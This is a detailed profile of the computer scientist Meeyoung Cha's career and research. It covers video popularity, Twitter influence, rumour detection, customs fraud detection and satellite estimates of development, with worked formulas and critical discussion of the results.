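# Meeyoung Cha: career and research, from KAIST to the Max Planck Society

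## Training at KAIST and the first studies of online video, 1997 to 2008

Meeyoung Cha (born 1979), also known as Mia, is a South Korean computer scientist who studies how information spreads through society. She is one of the scientific directors of a research institute in Bochum, Germany, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP), and leads a department there. Her field is computational social science, which uses large data sets and computing methods to study social questions. She first worked on computer networks, where she began to study people's habits because those habits determine how much traffic a network has to carry.

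Cha has spent most of her career at three organisations. KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a university in Daejeon where she took all her degrees and later became a professor. The Institute for Basic Science (IBS) is a South Korean organisation for long-term basic research. South Korea modelled it on the Max Planck Society's research institutes in Germany, which do the same kind of work. The dates below come from IBS's *이력서* (her CV as of 2023), except the last, which comes from Finn Brockerhoff's 2024 profile of her in the Max Planck Society's magazine.

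- February 2008 to May 2010: postdoctoral researcher, Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), Saarbrücken
- May 2010 to February 2014: assistant professor, Graduate School of Culture Technology, KAIST
- March 2014 to July 2017: associate professor in the same school
- August 2015 to July 2016: visiting professor, data science team, Facebook
- From August 2017: associate professor, School of Computing, KAIST
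- From January 2019: chief investigator (leader of a research group), IBS
- From December 2023: scientific director, MPI-SP, Bochum

She has kept joint positions at KAIST and IBS since the move to Bochum, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Meeyoung Cha, Ph.D*.

### Degrees and thesis

Cha wanted to be an astrophysicist, but KAIST had no degree in astrophysics. She entered the university in 1997 and studied computer science, earning a bachelor's degree in 2002, a master's in 2004 and a doctorate in 2008. Her master's thesis, under Kim Taewhan, was on low-power encoding for buses, the parallel wires that carry bits between the parts of a circuit. A wire uses energy whenever it flips between 0 and 1, and neighbouring wires that flip in opposite directions slow each other down, so a good encoding rewrites the bits to reduce such flips.

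For her doctorate she moved to networks and to a new adviser, Sue Moon, who also co-wrote the early papers on networks and video. Cha's thesis, *Network support for emerging multimedia streaming services* (2008), addressed a problem with IPTV, the television service that telephone companies had begun to sell over their internet networks. A network splits a video into packets and passes them from router to router. In the magazine profile, Cha recalled that some routes were overloaded, so packets never arrived and the picture broke up. She looked for an algorithm that would find the best detours around each overloaded route.

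Cha had already used detours in *Placing Relay Nodes for Intra-Domain Path Diversity*, a 2006 paper she wrote with Moon and two others, partly while visiting DIMACS, a centre for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science. The paper deals with network failures rather than congestion. Links and routers fail often, and the remaining routers need seconds or even minutes to settle on new routes. Packets sent in the meantime can get lost. Cha, Moon and their colleagues proposed sending each packet twice, once along the default route and once through a relay, a router chosen so that the detour shares as few links as possible with the default route. A single failure then usually leaves one copy intact.

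The hard part is deciding which routers should be relays. In some realistic layouts about three quarters of all pairs of endpoints have no completely separate detour, so Cha and colleagues gave each candidate relay a penalty, the probability that one random link failure cuts both routes:

penalty = (1 / number of links) × Σ (share of default traffic on the link × share of detour traffic on the link)

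The sum runs over all links. The penalty is zero if the two routes share no links, and 1/200 if they share one link, all the traffic crosses it and the network has 200 links. A greedy procedure, which repeatedly adds the relay that lowers the total penalty most, came very close to the optimum in networks small enough for the optimum to be computed.

They then simulated six months of real failures on the backbone of a large internet provider, with about 100 routers and either three or five relays. The relays gave complete protection in 75.3% of failures, and in 92.8% they protected more than 99% of the traffic. The simulation used hypothetical traffic, with equal amounts between all pairs of endpoints. Sending everything twice doubles the bandwidth used, which they thought reasonable for internet telephony because it needs so little.

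Television traffic is much heavier, so for IPTV Cha used an integer linear programme, a method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices that meets a set of constraints. But such a design depends on the demand on the network, and she came to think that the best route in practice depended heavily on viewers' habits. She therefore added to her thesis an analysis of what a quarter of a million IPTV users watched.

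### What the television logs showed

Cha, Rodriguez and colleagues (2008) gave a full account of such viewing data in *Watching Television Over an IP Network*. Pablo Rodriguez worked at Telefónica Research in Barcelona, where Cha had been an intern. The paper appeared in October 2008, when she was already in Saarbrücken.

Cable and satellite systems send every channel to every home, so their operators cannot tell what a household is watching. The IPTV network that Cha and colleagues studied sent each home only one channel at a time, because the last stretch of line had limited capacity. When a viewer changed channel, the set-top box sent one message to leave the old channel and another to join the new one. An operator gave the researchers these messages for 250,000 households and 150 channels from May to October 2007.

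A log of button presses doesn't directly measure attention, so they classified the time between presses by length. Under a minute counted as surfing, a minute to an hour as viewing, and more than an hour as being away, because most people left the box running after they switched off the television. Over 60% of channel changes came within ten seconds of the previous one, and about 62% were to the next channel up or down. The top 10% of channels held nearly 80% of the audience at any moment, but those channels changed through the day, and only one stayed in the top ten throughout.

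Channel surfing matters most to an engineer because every change of channel on IPTV is a request that the network has to serve, usually for a channel the viewer abandons at once, whereas surfing adds no load to a cable network. Viewers also left popular channels in bursts, at up to five times the usual rate, when a programme ended or the advertisements began. These bursts are a problem for a peer-to-peer design, in which viewers' boxes pass the video to each other, because many of the boxes supplying a channel leave it at the same time. Cha still studied a peer-to-peer system under the telephone company's control in her thesis, because she found that the existing design would not scale to more channels and more on-demand viewing. In related work with Rodriguez, Moon and Jon Crowcroft, she had estimated that help from viewers' boxes could cut the server load of a rewind service to 5%.

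Under the study's definitions, someone who sits through a long film without touching the remote counts as away. This probably helps explain why the measured average was only 2.54 hours of television per household a day, compared with the more than eight hours that the ratings company Nielsen reported for American households. Cha and colleagues repeated most of the analysis with other thresholds and found little change in the patterns.

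Cha's later description of the work also differs from this study. According to Brockerhoff, she concluded that the load on routes follows a predictable pattern shaped by population density, age and political orientation. The 2008 paper has location data but no demographic data. Cha and colleagues found differences of up to 20% between regions in what people watched. Age and politics may well explain some of that, but nobody could have established it from these logs.

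### The YouTube study

Cha's first YouTube paper, *I Tube, You Tube, Everybody Tubes* (Cha, Kwak and colleagues, 2007), came out in October 2007. She did the work as an intern at Telefónica Research, with Rodriguez, Moon, and Haewoon Kwak and Yong-Yeol Ahn of KAIST. The paper examined how attention spreads over a large amount of user-generated content, meaning material uploaded by ordinary users. Unlike television, YouTube had no schedule or limited set of channels, and anyone could add to it. Users uploaded 65,000 videos a day, so in 15 days the site gained as many videos as there were titles in the largest online film database.

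Cha and colleagues used a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their contents, to go through the index pages of two YouTube categories and record details such as each video's length, views and ratings. They collected 1,687,506 videos with 3.7 billion views from Entertainment in a single pass in December 2006. They collected another 252,255 videos with 540 million views from Science & Technology, which they crawled daily for six days in January 2007, and again in February and March, to track how the counts grew. They added 196,037 videos from Daum, a Korean service, and put much of the data online for others to use.

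The most popular 10% of videos had drawn nearly 80% of the views. This surprised the researchers, because a larger selection would be expected to spread views more widely. On PowerInfo, a Chinese video-on-demand service with a smaller selection, the top 10% drew 60% of requests.

In a power law, the number of videos with x views is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 2, videos with 200 views are a quarter as common as videos with 100, and videos with 200,000 are a quarter as common as videos with 100,000. The ratio is the same at every scale, so the distribution forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A rich-get-richer process, in which a video gains new viewers at a rate proportional to the number who have already watched it, produces this pattern. Cha and colleagues plotted four categories of videos from YouTube and Daum and found the straight line over more than two orders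 of magnitude, with exponents between 1.5 and 2.5.

In YouTube's Science & Technology and Daum's Food category, the line bent sharply downwards among the biggest hits. The curve that fitted best was a power law with an exponential cutoff:

x^(−α) × e^(−λx)

The added factor is close to 1 for videos with far fewer than 1/λ views. Above 1/λ, it shrinks so fast that it outweighs the power law. The most popular videos therefore had fewer views than the rich-get-richer rule predicts.

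To explain why hits fell short, Cha and colleagues favored the idea, from research on file sharing by Krishna Gummadi, later her postdoctoral adviser, and others, that people fetch a file that never changes at most once. A video can therefore run out of new viewers, unlike a news page that the same people visit every day. Videos dropping out of circulation as they age was a less likely explanation, because 80% of the videos that people requested on a given day were more than a month old, and the shortfall appeared at all ages. It was also less likely that hits fell short because users see only a fraction of the videos available, since such sites display their hits prominently and hits should therefore be affected least.

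They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 videos and either 2,000 or 10,000 users, who made 10 or 50 requests each. The line stayed straight when users could request the same video more than once and bent when they could not. The bend grew with more requests per user or fewer videos, but adding users alone made little difference. The crawled data showed a similar pattern, with a clean power law for the views of a single day and a bend in the totals over longer periods. This is the most convincing argument in the paper, although the crawl did not record individual viewers, so nobody could check how often one person replays a video.

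The least-watched videos, which make up the long tail, also fell short of the straight line. Many home videos may interest only the family, uploaders may have picked out their better clips, or search and recommendation engines may hide less popular videos by favouring those already popular. Cha and colleagues leaned towards the last explanation, partly because the cutoff curve fitted better than a log-normal one, which they would have expected from natural differences in quality. The shortfall was also smaller for day-old videos, which had been exposed to this filtering for less time than older ones. The team calculated that removing the filtering, if it was the cause, could increase total views by 45% in Entertainment and 42% in Science & Technology. The estimated gains were 4% and 14% in Daum's much smaller Travel and Food categories, where people can find videos anyway.

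Those percentages look too high. They rest on the assumptions that views would naturally follow the straight line and that views of obscure videos would add to existing viewing, though people would presumably watch less of something else. Cha and her colleagues called for further study of the cause.

The skew was more dependably useful for caching, or keeping copies of files near users so that the main servers don't have to send them every time. In a simulation on six days of Science & Technology traffic, a fixed cache holding the 16% of videos with the most long-term views handled about 73% of requests. Adding space for each day's 10,000 most popular videos raised that to about 83%, although the researchers' conclusion puts the saving from simple caches at up to 50%. A site could also choose early what to store, because a video's views after two days correlated at 0.84 with its views after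 90. Sharing between users could also reduce the server load, by 41% if people passed on a video only while watching it and by 98.7% if they did so for a day. The researchers describe all these savings as optimistic upper bounds.

View counts were a rough measure of popularity. Cha and colleagues asked 51 volunteers to look for copies of 216 videos from the Entertainment top 10,000, and they found 1,224 copies of 184 of the videos. In a few cases the copies together had over a hundred times the views of the original, so a ranking by views would badly underrate the original. Duplicates could also fill up a recommendation list.

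A crawl of this kind collects totals for each video, not who watched, where they were, whether they finished, or what else the site had offered them. The lack of data on what the site offered most weakens the argument about recommendation, because Cha and colleagues inferred the filtering from the shape of a curve without seeing what the engine recommended. The crawl also missed videos deleted before the crawler reached them. Two categories at the start of 2007 are weak evidence for claims about all of YouTube at the time, and even weaker evidence for claims about YouTube now.

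The paper won the best paper award at the 2007 Internet Measurement Conference, and Cha, Kwak and colleagues published a journal version, *Analyzing the Video Popularity Characteristics of Large-Scale User Generated Content Systems* (2009). In 2022 the 2007 paper was one of five to receive the conference's test-of-time award (ACM SIGCOMM, *IMC test of time award*). When the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) asked her in an interview why it had lasted, Cha named algorithmic amplification, popularity bias and the uneven visibility of content as problems that persist. She and her co-authors had measured the skew in video popularity in 2007, but amplification by algorithms was then only their best guess about the tail of the distribution.

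## Saarbrücken, the KAIST faculty and Facebook, 2008 to 2018

Cha moved to Saarbrücken in 2008 to work at MPI-SWS with Krishna Gummadi, whose research on file sharing had helped her explain why YouTube's biggest hits drew fewer views than expected. According to the Max Planck Society's profile, her work there focused increasingly on social questions, and she wanted to know how people connect through social media. She and Gummadi worked with Alan Mislove to study how information spread on the photo-sharing site Flickr, then turned to Twitter. Twitter was growing so fast that nearly three quarters of its users in August 2009 had joined that year.

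### The million follower fallacy

According to an old theory in communication research, a few unusually persuasive people set trends for everyone else, so a marketing campaign only has to win them over. In 2007 Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds challenged this theory with simulations in which a trend's success depended more on how receptive the public was than on who started it. Neither side had much data on real people.

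In *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (2010), Cha, Hamed Haddadi, Fabrício Benevenuto and Gummadi checked whether the users with the most followers were also the ones who got others to respond. The subtitle, "The Million Follower Fallacy", comes from A. Avnit, who had pointed out in 2009 that some people follow others back out of politeness and that many don't read everything they receive.

Twitter's administrators gave 58 of the team's servers permission to collect data on a large scale. In August 2009 the researchers tried every account number from 0 to 80 million and found 54,981,152 accounts in use, with 1.96 billion follow links and 1.76 billion tweets. They left out private accounts, about 8% of the total, and ranked only the 6,189,636 users who had posted at least ten tweets and had a valid screen name. They compared three measures:

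- followers, which give the size of a user's audience
- retweets, the number of times others passed on a user's posts, which people marked by typing "RT" or "via" and the user's name
- mentions, the number of other tweets that contained the user's name

Each user received a rank on each measure. To compare two rankings, Cha and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (N³ − N)

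Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the ranks of user i on the two measures and N is the number of users. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they have little to do with each other. Because the formula uses ranks, a celebrity with millions of followers doesn't swamp everyone else. Here it is for five invented users:

| User | Followers | Retweets | Rank by followers | Rank by retweets | Squared difference |
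|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 40 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 200,000 | 300 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 50,000 | 900 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 8,000 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 1,000 | 120 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, and N³ − N is 120, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. User A has a thousand times as many followers as user E but only a third of the retweets.

Among Twitter's most followed users, the real figure was about the same:

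| Rankings compared | All 6.2 million users | Top 10% by followers | Top 1% by followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers and retweets | 0.549 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Followers and mentions | 0.638 | 0.286 | 0.309 |
| Retweets and mentions | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.605 |

Cha and colleagues distrusted the figures for all users because of ties. Users with the same count share the average of their ranks, and many of the least followed users had no retweets or mentions. Ties can raise the result substantially. If nobody had retweeted any of the five invented users, all five would share rank 3, the squared differences would add up to 10, and the formula would give 0.5, even though the retweets would contain no information. The result would be the same for any number of users. Statistical software usually corrects for ties, but the formula in the paper does not, so if the researchers used it as printed,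 much of the 0.549 may be an artefact of ties.

The low correlations for the top users also have a weakness. Picking people with many followers narrows the range of follower counts, which by itself weakens any correlation with followers, just as height is a poor guide to who plays best in a professional basketball team. The team got similar results when they picked the top users by retweets or mentions, but that also narrows the range of one of the measures. The correlation across all of Twitter is therefore probably stronger than 0.1. The title still holds up because it is about people who already have huge audiences, and among them follower count is a very poor guide to whose posts spread. Only Ashton Kutcher and Puff Daddy were in the top 20 on all three measures. The most followed were a mixture of news outlets, politicians and celebrities, the most retweeted were mainly news sites and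 services that collect links, and the most mentioned were mostly celebrities.

The researchers treated influence as a person's potential to lead others to do something, and retweeting fits that meaning. But a retweet doesn't show that anyone agreed or changed their mind, and a mention can be an insult, so these counts are closer to measures of attention than of persuasion. Retweet totals also depend on how much a person posts. When the team divided retweets by the number of tweets, local opinion leaders ranked highest. The team went back to plain totals because the divided figures missed the users with the most retweets, but that choice largely determines who counts as influential.

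The same problem affects their finding that influence carries over from one subject to another. They took 13,219 users who had tweeted about the Iranian election, swine flu and Michael Jackson's death, and compared their ranks on each pair of topics. Among those with more followers, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.80. They concluded that popular figures could spread information outside their own field. But the five most retweeted accounts on Iran, which also kept their order on the other two topics, were all news sources or link collectors such as Time and Mashable. An outlet that covers everything will rank high on every topic, so an advertiser can't infer from its ranks whether an actor could promote a car.

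They also concluded that people gain influence through sustained effort, not by accident. Of 60 users who had tweeted about only one of the three events, those who kept all their tweets to a single topic gained the most influence. But the 60 were the users with the most followers on each topic, and nobody counted the people who tried just as hard without success. They warn that a related analysis, of 233 users who were already prominent, looks back at people who became popular and does not show causes. That limitation also applies to the analysis of the 60 users.

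Researchers had cited the paper almost 5,000 times by 2024, according to the Max Planck Society. In 2020 it won the test-of-time award of the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), where Cha had presented it ten years earlier.

### Back at KAIST

Cha returned to KAIST's Graduate School of Culture Technology in 2010. She continued to work with Gummadi, and in 2012 they won the ICWSM best paper award with Farshad Kooti, Haeryun Yang and Winter Mason for *The Emergence of Conventions in Online Social Networks*.

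That paper explains where the "RT" and "via" of the earlier study came from. Twitter at first had no repost button, so users invented several markers to show that they were copying a tweet and to credit its author. Only two became widely used. The inventors and early adopters were active, well-connected members of the community. The markers spread through dense groups of people who followed each other, so no single user was essential to their success. This fits Watts and Dodds's view better than the old theory of a few persuasive people, although the early adopters were far from average users.

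### Rumours that keep coming back

At KAIST Cha began to study what people spread as well as who spreads it. She wrote *Prominent Features of Rumor Propagation in Online Social Media* (2013) with Sejeong Kwon, a doctoral student at her school, Kyomin Jung of Seoul National University, and Wei Chen and Yajun Wang of Microsoft Research Asia. They examined millions of tweets about more than 100 events and classed each event as a rumour or a non-rumour. For example, they classed a claimed Bigfoot sighting as a rumour and the news that Twitter would buy a company called Summize as a non-rumour.

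*How rumors spread in online social media* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2015) describes three kinds of signal that separated rumours from other news. In timing, rumours flared up repeatedly, more than other news did. In structure, they passed through people with few followers, and many of those who took part had no link to anyone else who did. In language, tweets about rumours contained more denial and speculation. A classifier that combined the signals reached a precision and recall of 87% to 92%. Precision is the share of events flagged as rumours that are rumours, and recall is the share of rumours that the classifier finds.

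To describe the repeated bursts, the team extended SpikeM, an existing model that treats news like an infection. Kwon, Cha and Jung (2017), in *Rumor Detection over Varying Time Windows*, give the extended version:

ΔB(n+1) = p(n+1) × [(β/N) × U(n) × Σ(ΔB(t) + S(t) + q(t)) × (n+1−t)^(−1.5) + ε]

ΔB(n+1) is the number of people who newly pick up the story on day n+1. It grows with U(n), the number who haven't picked it up yet, and with β, the strength of infection, and N is everyone involved. The sum runs over all days since the story began. Its last factor makes people less infectious as time passes: those who joined one day ago count fully, and those who joined four days ago count for an eighth. S is the initial burst, p allows for daily or weekly habits, and ε is noise. The new part is q, a series of pushes from outside:

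q(t) = q_a × [1 + sin(2π(t + q_s)/q_p)]

If q_p is ten days, the push peaks every ten days at twice q_a and falls to zero halfway between peaks. The term q_s shifts the cycle earlier or later. If q_a is zero, there is no repeated push and the model reduces to SpikeM.

A rumour might revive because it reaches people who haven't heard it or because someone promotes it again, and the model doesn't distinguish between these causes. Kwon and colleagues described the real bursts as irregular but assumed a regular cycle for simplicity. The model is therefore more useful for summarising a rumour's history in a few numbers for a classifier than for explaining why the rumour came back.

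### The year at Facebook

Cha was a visiting professor at Facebook in Menlo Park, California, in 2015 and 2016. Her host was Lada Adamic, who studies how information spreads through networks. According to KAIST's staff profile *Meeyoung Cha*, she was the first scholar in Asia to hold such a post.

Cha found it exciting to see in detail how Facebook worked, and in the Max Planck Society's profile she compared having access to its data to being a child in a sweet shop. She also wanted to go deeper into basic research, and got the chance at IBS in 2019. Neither the profile nor her IBS CV mentions a paper that came out of the visit, although the CV has no list of publications. The CV does mention that researchers at Facebook and Google have used her work on detecting fake news, but not which methods they used or for what. A rumour detector she helped develop appeared in July 2016, at the end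 of her stay, but it used posts from Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo.

### The neural-network detector

The 2013 classifier depended on signals that people had defined by hand. *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) used a neural network to learn the signals instead. Jing Ma was the lead author, and the six co-authors included Gao, Kwon and Cha.

A recurrent neural network reads posts about an event in the order in which they appeared and keeps a running summary, in the form of a list of numbers. It takes in the words of each new batch of posts, with more weight on words that are frequent in that batch and rare elsewhere. The better versions of the detector used gated units, which learn how much of the old summary to keep:

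new summary = (1 − z) × old summary + z × candidate summary

The candidate combines the new posts with the network's existing summary. The network calculates z, between 0 and 1, separately for each number in the summary. If z is close to 0, a doubt raised early stays in the summary until later posts confirm or refute it. This matters because people dispute a claim bit by bit, and the posts containing the evidence may be far apart.

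The Weibo data contained 4,664 events (2,313 rumours and 2,351 non-rumours) and 3.8 million posts. The rumour labels came from Weibo's centre for handling reports of misinformation, so the network learned to recognise the kind of claim that users report. The version with two layers of gated units classified 91.0% of the events correctly, compared with 85.7% for an earlier detector that tracked hand-picked signals over time, according to *Enhancing Rumor Detection in Social Media Using Dynamic Propagation Structures* (2020).

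Results from other teams were lower. The same comparison also included 1,158 Twitter events, on which the two-layer network scored only 76.9%. In *Call Attention to Rumors* (2017), a multi-layer network of the same type had precision and recall of about 82% on Weibo. The datasets differed, so these results don't show that the original figure was wrong, but users should not expect 91% on new material.

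The even split between rumours and non-rumours also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 events are rumours and that the detector is right 91% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 91 rumours and raise 891 false alarms, so about nine in ten warnings will be wrong. That could still be useful to a fact-checker who needs a shortlist, but not to a platform that wants to delete posts automatically.

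Speed was also a problem. Ma and colleagues found that their network detected rumours faster than earlier methods and leading debunking services. But it still needed people to react to a rumour first, and *A Gradient Tree Boosting based Approach to Rumor Detecting on Sina Weibo* (2018) argues that by the time such detectors have enough reactions to be accurate, the rumour has already spread fairly widely.

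### What is missing in the first days

The 2013 study used about two months of tweets, by which time a warning is of little use. Kwon, Cha and Jung's 2017 paper compared the first 3, 7, 14, 28 and 56 days and shows how much the results depend on the length of the observation period. Its shortest period was three days, so it gives no direct evidence about a rumour's first hours.

The tweets came from the crawl that Cha and her colleagues had made in 2009 for the influence study. Kwon and colleagues took popular rumours from Snopes and another website that collects them, and other events from news sites. They counted a claim as a rumour if it was unverified when it circulated and later proved false or stayed unverified. Four people judged each event from four random tweets and the links in them, and the team kept an event if at least three of the four people agreed. This left 111 of the 130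 events, including 60 rumours.

The researchers scored each kind of signal with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Information about the users, such as how many followers they had, scored 0.76 after three days but got worse with time, as more people joined in and the two groups of users became more alike. The structure of the network was hardly better than guessing at first and reached 0.79 later. The timing of the bursts scored 0.88 after 56 days but was of little use before that. After three days, there are only three daily totals from which to estimate the eleven quantities in the model of repeated bursts.

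Language was the only signal that worked throughout, with scores between 0.80 and 0.86. Rumour tweets had more words like "not", "maybe" and "guess". One user passed on a claim that the actress Emma Watson had died but refused to believe it unless the BBC reported it. With up to 28 days of data, language alone did better than all the signals together, because the others mostly added noise. With all 56 days, the combined signals reached 0.90.

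The practical advice is to start with the wording and the users, which are available early and don't require a map of the whole network. This is sensible, but the sample makes the scores hard to generalise. Rumours came from collections of urban legends and non-rumours from news sites, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell legends from news. News outlets have many followers and write in a factual style, which would produce some of the same differences even if nobody doubted anything. Each test also used only a third of the 111 events, so a single event shifts the accuracy by almost three percentage points. The team repeated the test ten times, which averages out chance differences between splits but doesn't add any events.

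The paper came out in January 2017, and in August Cha moved to KAIST's School of Computing.

### Rumour detection since then

Later detectors extended the neural networks. Some learn which words to weight most heavily, which raised precision and recall on Weibo to about 87% and 86% in *Call Attention to Rumors*. Others follow the tree of replies and reposts, add images, or compare the emotions in a post with those in the comments, according to *Research Status of Deep Learning Methods for Rumor Detection* (2022).

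In her 2025 interview with the ACM, Cha said that misinformation is increasingly AI-generated and does its harm faster than detection systems can respond. Her group therefore concentrates on the social and psychological reasons why it spreads, alongside newer work on recognising AI-generated text. Language models can also check a claim against sources they look up, whereas the detectors of 2013 to 2017 relied on how people reacted to a claim and passed it on. Automated accounts can now imitate such reactions convincingly, so replies expressing doubt are probably a less reliable sign of a rumour than they were in 2009.

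## The Data Science Group at the Institute for Basic Science, 2019 to 2024

In January 2019, Cha and the mathematician Oum Sang-il became the founding chief investigators of IBS's Pioneer Research Center for Mathematical and Computational Sciences, where she led the Data Science Group. IBS supports risky projects, and Cha told the Max Planck Society's magazine that she had much more freedom there to decide what to study.

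She calls her work "actionable basic science", which Daum News' *Yumin Awards honor KAIST Professor Meeyoung Cha for work on AI* explains as computer science whose results bear directly on social problems. According to her CV from IBS, the group's subjects are more alike than they seem, since fake news and false customs declarations are both made-up data and similar methods should detect them. The likeness is fairly loose, because Cha's rumour detectors relied on how people reacted to a claim, and people don't share customs declarations as they share rumours.

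### Customs fraud

Importers who want to pay less duty usually declare goods at less than their real value. They can also declare goods as something else, for example a television (8% duty) as a computer monitor (no duty). Customs offices in rich countries reportedly can't inspect more than about 5% of shipments, so they have to choose carefully which ones to inspect.

In September 2019 the World Customs Organization (WCO) started a project called BACUDA to help its member customs administrations analyse their data. The name stands for "Band of Customs Data Analysts" and is also Korean for "to change". Sundong Kim, a research fellow in Cha's group, led much of the group's customs work, according to the IBS Data Science Group.

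*DATE* (Kim, Tsai et al., 2020) presented the project's main model, built with researchers from National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, the WCO and the Nigeria Customs Service. The team used 1,932,151 Nigerian import declarations from 2013 to 2017. Nigeria inspected nearly every shipment, so the team knew which declarations were fraudulent, even among those no officer would have chosen to inspect.

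DATE first runs each declaration through 100 decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about such things as price, weight and the importer's record. The path through a tree amounts to a rule, such as "heavier than 100 kg and more than five items". A neural network then works out how much each rule should count for this importer and this type of goods. It gives rule i a score aᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

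weight of rule i = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

If there were only two rules, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. Officers can look up the rules with the largest weights to see why the model picked a shipment, which helps them justify a delay to the trader.

From the weighted rules the network predicts both the probability of fraud and the extra revenue that an inspection would bring in. It learns the two together by minimising

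loss = fraud error + α × revenue error + a penalty against overfitting

where Kim and colleagues set α to 10. A customs office can then rank shipments by either prediction and inspect from the top of the list.

The team trained the model on data up to 2016 and tested it on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. These are the results if officers inspect only the top 1% of each list:

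| Ranking method | Inspected shipments that were fraudulent | Share of all fraud caught | Share of extra revenue collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most valuable goods first | 2.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Importers with the worst record first | 11.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| XGBoost (decision trees only) | 90.0% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| TEM (an earlier model with attention weights) | 88.7% | 39.6% | 39.5% |
| DATE, ranked by fraud | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
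| DATE, ranked by revenue | 82.3% | 36.6% | 49.3% |

The paper's abstract gives DATE's precision as 92.7% and its share of revenue as 49.3%, but no single ranking achieved both. DATE was only slightly better than XGBoost, a standard method, at finding fraud, and its main advantage was finding the fraud that cost the state most. With 10% of shipments inspected, it caught about 90% of the fraud and 89% of the revenue.

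A flaw in the data makes these figures less certain. When Nigerian officers found a fraud, they corrected the declared value, and because of a technical fault the team received only the corrected values for those shipments. The model therefore learned partly from values set only after an inspection. Fraudulent shipments had values 66% higher on average than typical ones, so the team multiplied those shipments' values and taxes by 0.6 and repeated the test. Precision in the top 1% hardly changed, but the share of revenue from inspecting 5% fell from 84% to 78%. Traces of the corrections may have remained, because multiplying values and taxes by the same number doesn't change the ratio of tax to value, which the model uses.

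### The claim of "40 times"

Daum News reported in 2024 that Nigerian customs had used the algorithm to detect fraud up to 40 times more efficiently than with existing methods. The same figure had appeared by May 2020 in *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* (Hwang, 2020), which attributed it to a pilot at two Nigerian ports and compared the algorithm with full inspection.

It almost certainly comes from the test on old data. Officers who inspected 1% of the 2017 shipments at random would find fraud in 2.24% of them, or about 62 cases. With DATE's list they would find it in 92.7%, or about 2,560 cases, which is 41 times as many. That gain applies only to the top 1%, and an office that stopped there would miss nearly 59% of the fraud that full inspection catches. If officers inspected 10% of shipments, DATE's list would find nine times as much fraud as random selection. Compared with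 XGBoost, an existing method in the ordinary sense, DATE found only 1.03 times as much fraud in the top 1%.

The pilot began in March 2020. According to the World Customs Organization's *Nigeria Customs embraces data analytics with the WCO's support* (2020), analysts would use the new algorithms on imports through Tin Can Island, near Lagos, and traditional methods on those through Onne, and then compare the results. Two months later, the organization's *WCO BACUDA experts develop and share a neural network model* (2020) described a test of DATE at both ports, which would leave neither for comparison, and gave no figure for the gain. In Taiwan Today's *Taiwan, SKorea, World Customs Organization team up on data analysis project* (2020), Li Cheng-te, one of the Taiwanese researchers, called the first results encouraging and said that officers were detecting more fraud, again without figures.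 The press claim is therefore best read as a laboratory result that reporters attributed to the ports. Both press reports also credit the algorithm with catching smugglers, but the paper excludes goods that nobody declares.

The World Customs Organization (WCO) made DATE free to download, and in June 2022 it released a simpler version with a course in English and French (WCO, *An analytic model for fraud detection and advanced online course*, 2022). IBS signed a three-year agreement with South Korea's customs service in February 2021. One result was a model that suggests three possible tariff codes from a description of goods and shows past cases that support them.

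A country that inspects fewer shipments because of DATE will learn less about the ones it lets through, and fraudsters change their methods. Kim and Cha's group went on to study how to combine a model with human inspectors and how to cope with changing fraud, according to the IBS Data Science Group's list of papers. In *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*, Park, Kim and Cha proposed a shared memory bank through which customs administrations could help countries with too little data of their own.

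### Economic development from satellite images

Computer models can estimate wealth from satellite images, but they normally have to learn from existing wealth measurements, which the countries that most need such estimates often lack. Nigeria had almost complete records, but North Korea's last official population figures by county date from 2008.

Ahn, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A human-machine collaborative approach measures economic development using satellite imagery*, replaced the measurements with human judgement. Donghyun Ahn of KAIST and Jeasurk Yang of the National University of Singapore were the lead authors, and Cha worked with them and with economists including Jihee Kim of KAIST. They divided the country into squares of about 2.45 by 2.45 km, or six square kilometres. (Daum News gives the size as six kilometres by six, probably by mistake.)

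A computer first sorted the images into clusters of similar scenes, such as dense housing, rice fields or forest. Experts then ranked the clusters by how developed they looked, which was much less work than rating every image. They didn't have to compare every pair. An expert might rank a city above a village and a village above a forest, for example, but not rank a fishing port against a rice-growing area. The team merged the experts' rankings and trained a neural network to give every image a score consistent with the merged order. The network can therefore give different scores to two images from the same cluster, which the experts never compared.

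The researchers checked the scores against a 2014 South Korean map of buildings that covers 70% of North Korea. The rank correlation between a square's score and its building area was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for a model trained on another country and applied to North Korea. The team also compared the scores with the 2008 population figures and with the number of companies that North Korean news outlets mentioned in each district. In Nepal, Myanmar, Cambodia, Bangladesh and Laos, where official statistics exist, the method did about as well as it had in North Korea and often beat estimates from night-time lights.

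These checks are good evidence that the scores show where people live and build, but weaker evidence of how well people live. The experts could see buildings in the images, so a high correlation with building area is partly a result of the method, and a crowded poor district may score higher than a comfortable rural one.

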